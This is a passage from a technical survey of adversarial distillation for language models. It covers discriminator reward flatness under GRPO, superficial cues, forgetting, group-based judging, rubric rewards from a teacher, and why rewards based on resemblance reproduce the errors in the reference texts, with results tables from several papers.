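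Recent systems such as RAL, VARL and the live-music accompanist skip updates to the discriminator when it gets too far ahead of the generator. GRPO also helps, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Two answers that score 0.001 and 0.002 then produce the same update as two that score 0.1 and 0.2. But the division magnifies noise as much as real differences.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the discriminator's training objective makes this worse. The paper studied GAD, whose loss for one student answer is $-\log\sigma(D_T-D_S)$, where $D_T$ and $D_S$ are the teacher's and the student's scores. This loss is convex, so for a given average student score, the average loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

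For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If one student answer scores 1 and the other −1, the average loss rises to 0.181. The discriminator's loss therefore doesn't directly reward ranking the student's answers, but GRPO learns only from that ranking.

An ideal discriminator would still give higher scores to student answers that are more typical of the teacher, because such scores minimize the loss over all possible answers. But two long answers are almost never identical, so a real discriminator can reach a low loss by telling the teacher's answers from the student's without learning much about which student answers are better.

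Cui and colleagues counted a group of eight answers as flat if the standard deviation of its scores was below 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at the same step. The share of flat groups stayed at about 8.5% throughout a 1,500-step run of GAD. When they added 5% noise to the scores, the highest-scoring answer in a group still ranked first 87% of the time. In a smaller model, sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of eight barely reduced the share of flat groups, from 8.0% to 6.8%.

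Their remedy has two parts. An extra term in the discriminator's loss pulls each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution. Before the generator's update, the training program raises the standardised scores to the power 1.5, keeping their signs, which widens the larger gaps. The share of flat groups fell below 2%, and the best answer stayed ranked first under noise 94% of the time. The next table gives a judge model's scores on chatbot prompts, where 50 means as good as the reference answer.

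| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token on the teacher's answers | 47.06 | 43.04 |
| GAD | 48.44 | 42.57 |
| GAD with both changes | 50.19 | 44.68 |

On its own, the first change lowered the Qwen student's score to 47.52 after one pass of adversarial training, but raised it to 49.60 after two, against 48.52 for plain GAD.

The remedy may also give different scores to equally good answers. In the corrected run, the only groups still flat were those with eight identical answers, and every group with differing answers had at least 81% of the overall spread in scores. Some prompts must have produced eight answers that were about equally good, yet their scores were still far apart, so the generator learned from gaps that meant little. The better test scores suggest that this did less harm than flat groups did.

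### Superficial clues

A discriminator learns whatever difference most easily separates its two sets of examples. Scialom and colleagues trained discriminators on news summaries sampled from one generator at different temperatures. The table shows the average probability each discriminator assigned to a summary being human-written.

| Discriminator trained on | Human summaries | Greedy summaries | Summaries at temperature 1 |
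|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy summaries | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Summaries at temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| A mixture, including random tokens | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The discriminator in the second row rated greedy summaries almost as human as the real ones, apparently because it had learned to detect the stray words that random sampling produces and greedy text lacks. The reward was therefore least reliable on greedy or nearly greedy text, which is what users often get. Training on a mixture of sampled and greedy summaries fixed this but somewhat reduced accuracy on human summaries. ColdGANs instead trains the discriminator on the same cautious samples that the generator learns from.

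Length and format are similar clues, so VARL filtered what its discriminators received. A discriminator can also take a shortcut by memorising the reference texts. ScratchGAN's results improved substantially with measures against this, such as randomly switching off parts of the discriminator during training, but the discriminator still memorised its examples when trained on a small collection of text.

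Each of these remedies removes a clue that someone had already noticed. A larger pretrained discriminator may capture more about meaning, but it can also detect subtler marks of machine writing that no reader cares about.

### Forgetting old faults

A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs can lose its ability to detect earlier ones. Scialom and colleagues saw a mild form of this, with their discriminator scoring current samples 0.23 on average and samples from one epoch earlier 0.31. If the problem gets worse, the generator can return to an old fault until the discriminator relearns to detect it, then switch to another.

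Early fixes helped little. ColdGANs drew 1% of the discriminator's examples from a store of old outputs, and removing the store hardly changed the results. For ScratchGAN, training against past versions of the networks was no better than ordinary training.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) uses far more old data. It keeps the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer, and draws half of every discriminator batch from them. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator needs no extra computation. The generator still learns only from its current answers.

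The researchers trained two student models on answers from GPT-5-Chat and had three judge models score them on four sets of prompts. The table gives averages over the four sets. A score of 50 again means as good as the reference.

| Student and judge | Next-token | GAD | GAD with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B judge | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-27B judge | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
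| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B judge | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B judge | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B judge | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B judge | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gains of 1 to 2 points are about as large as GAD's lead over next-token training. The new method did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these combinations share prompts and answers, so they are not independent. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers also varied less from step to step and fell below chance once instead of six times.

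Memory may not be the main reason for the improvement. The store covers only about the last 16 of 748 steps, so it can't prevent the return of a fault from hundreds of steps ago. It does stop the reward from reacting too strongly to a single batch. The paper gives an example in which the teacher writes answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student's latest proportions are 20% and 80%. The ideal scores of A and B then differ by 2.77. If half the batch consists of older answers split evenly between A and B, the difference is 2.01.

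Old answers also shift the target. Once the student in this example reaches 80% and 20%, it matches the teacher, so the gap should be 0. With the same old answers in the batch, the gap would still be 0.77 in favour of A, and the student would overshoot until those answers left the store. A short store limits this bias but also limits the memory.

The tests used greedy decoding, so temperature can't explain the gains, but they did not measure variety. The first text GANs looked better than they were because their tests did not measure it either.

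### Judging several texts at once

Although an ideal discriminator can detect collapse from single texts, a real one has limited capacity and may never learn the feature that the repeated texts share. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gives the discriminator several samples together, either all real or all generated, and has it classify them as a group. The discriminator can then use the similarity between two nearly identical texts as a sign that they were generated, even if it has never encountered their subject. An older method, minibatch discrimination, scores samples individually but also gives the discriminator a measure of how close each one is to the others in its batch.

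Lin and colleagues prove that judging samples together penalises collapse more than other errors. For example, suppose people write ten kinds of story equally often. Generator A never writes two of them and writes the other eight equally often. Generator B writes all ten, but it writes five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. The table shows how often the best possible discriminator could tell each generator's stories from human ones by their kinds alone.

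| Stories judged together | Generator A (omits two kinds) | Generator B (uneven) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 3 | 74% | 64% |

The two generators are equally easy to detect when stories are judged one at a time, but the one that leaves out some kinds of story is easier to detect when two or three are judged together.

The method needs little extra computation for images, since only the discriminator's first layer grows. In a test with points in 25 clusters, a generator trained against pairs covered all 25. The method is harder to apply to text. Most prompts have only one reference answer, so there is no set of real answers to compare with a set of generated ones. The policy gradient would also give every text in the set the same reward, including any that differed from the rest. GAD, RAL and VARL score one output at a time. GroupEval's judge reads eight texts together,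 but only to evaluate finished models.

### Rubrics as a rival

If the teacher model is available during training, it can score the student's answers itself. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 four of its own answers to a problem and eight of the student's, and had it write 4 to 12 weighted criteria. GPT-5.2 then checked each student answer against the criteria, without a label showing which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. The table shows the percentage of competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter student solved per attempt.

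| Training | AIME 2024 | HMMT, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 7.1 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 14.1 |
| One overall score from the teacher | 62.5 | 38.8 |
| Rubrics from the teacher | 65.0 | 41.7 |

Rubrics beat the discriminator by a wide margin, but a single score from the same teacher did almost as well. Most of the advantage therefore comes from having a strong model judge every answer rather than from splitting the judgment into criteria. GAD uses only stored answers from the teacher, so it needs fewer resources, but its discriminator must infer from examples what a good solution looks like. The rubrics also needed good examples, and the AIME score fell to 47.1 with one teacher answer instead of four.

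The criteria change as the student changes, so they are harder to exploit than a fixed reward. But they still apply to one answer at a time, so they don't protect against collapse.

### Resemblance is not quality

A discriminator rewards text for looking like the references, not for being true or good. Even an ideal discriminator rewards the generator for reproducing their mistakes. If 10% of the reference answers to a question are wrong and the generator is always right, a correct answer scores $0.9/(0.9+1)=0.47$ and a wrong one would score 1, so training pushes the generator towards being wrong 10% of the time.

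Wu and colleagues raise the related problem that a generated sentence may be better than the human one and still not earn a suitable reward. They attribute this to discriminators that score each sentence alone, so their discriminator compares the generated sentence with the human version. But it is trained to rank the human sentence higher in every pair, so the comparison does not remove the problem.

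Imitating a strong model's wording can also conflict with being right. Hong and colleagues measured how often correct answers to AIME problems outscored wrong ones. Scores from the rubrics put the correct answer first 90% of the time, but the probability that the teacher model gave to the answer did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This shows that typical wording can be a poor guide to correctness, but it doesn't test discriminators, since an ideal one would also take into account how probable the answer is for the student.

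Text GANs and next-token training both teach a model to match the reference texts, including their mistakes. This target is therefore no worse than that of ordinary imitation, but it is a disadvantage compared with using a unit test or a capable judge, which can reward an answer that is better than any reference.

Another reply is that a discriminator can learn to recognise correctness. This holds when the references are reliably right and the discriminator can tell right answers from wrong ones. RAL's larger judges learned to reward correct products and chemical formulas, and TextGAIL's discriminator could usually pick the sensible ending to a story. GAD's small gain on competition mathematics suggests that this ability can decline quickly as problems get harder. RAL's grant proposals looked real partly because they reported made-up preliminary findings.

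Imitation can also improve on individual references, because different writers make different mistakes. Three professional English speakers rated ColdGANs' questions 4.36 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.66 for the human ones. Scialom and colleagues suggest that people write more informally and make more grammatical errors. A question built from the most typical wording avoids most of those errors, but not a fault that most of the references share. The same raters scored ColdGANs lower than people on whether the passage answered the question, at 4.01 against 4.22.

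The most dependable remedy is to add a separate check, as VARL does. In the example with 10% wrong answers, multiplying the discriminator's score by a correctness check gives every wrong answer a score of zero, so the discriminator influences only the choice among correct ones. This works for code and arithmetic, where a program can check the answers. For stories, VARL used another language model as the check, and that model makes errors too. Developers can also remove bad references before training if they can recognise them.
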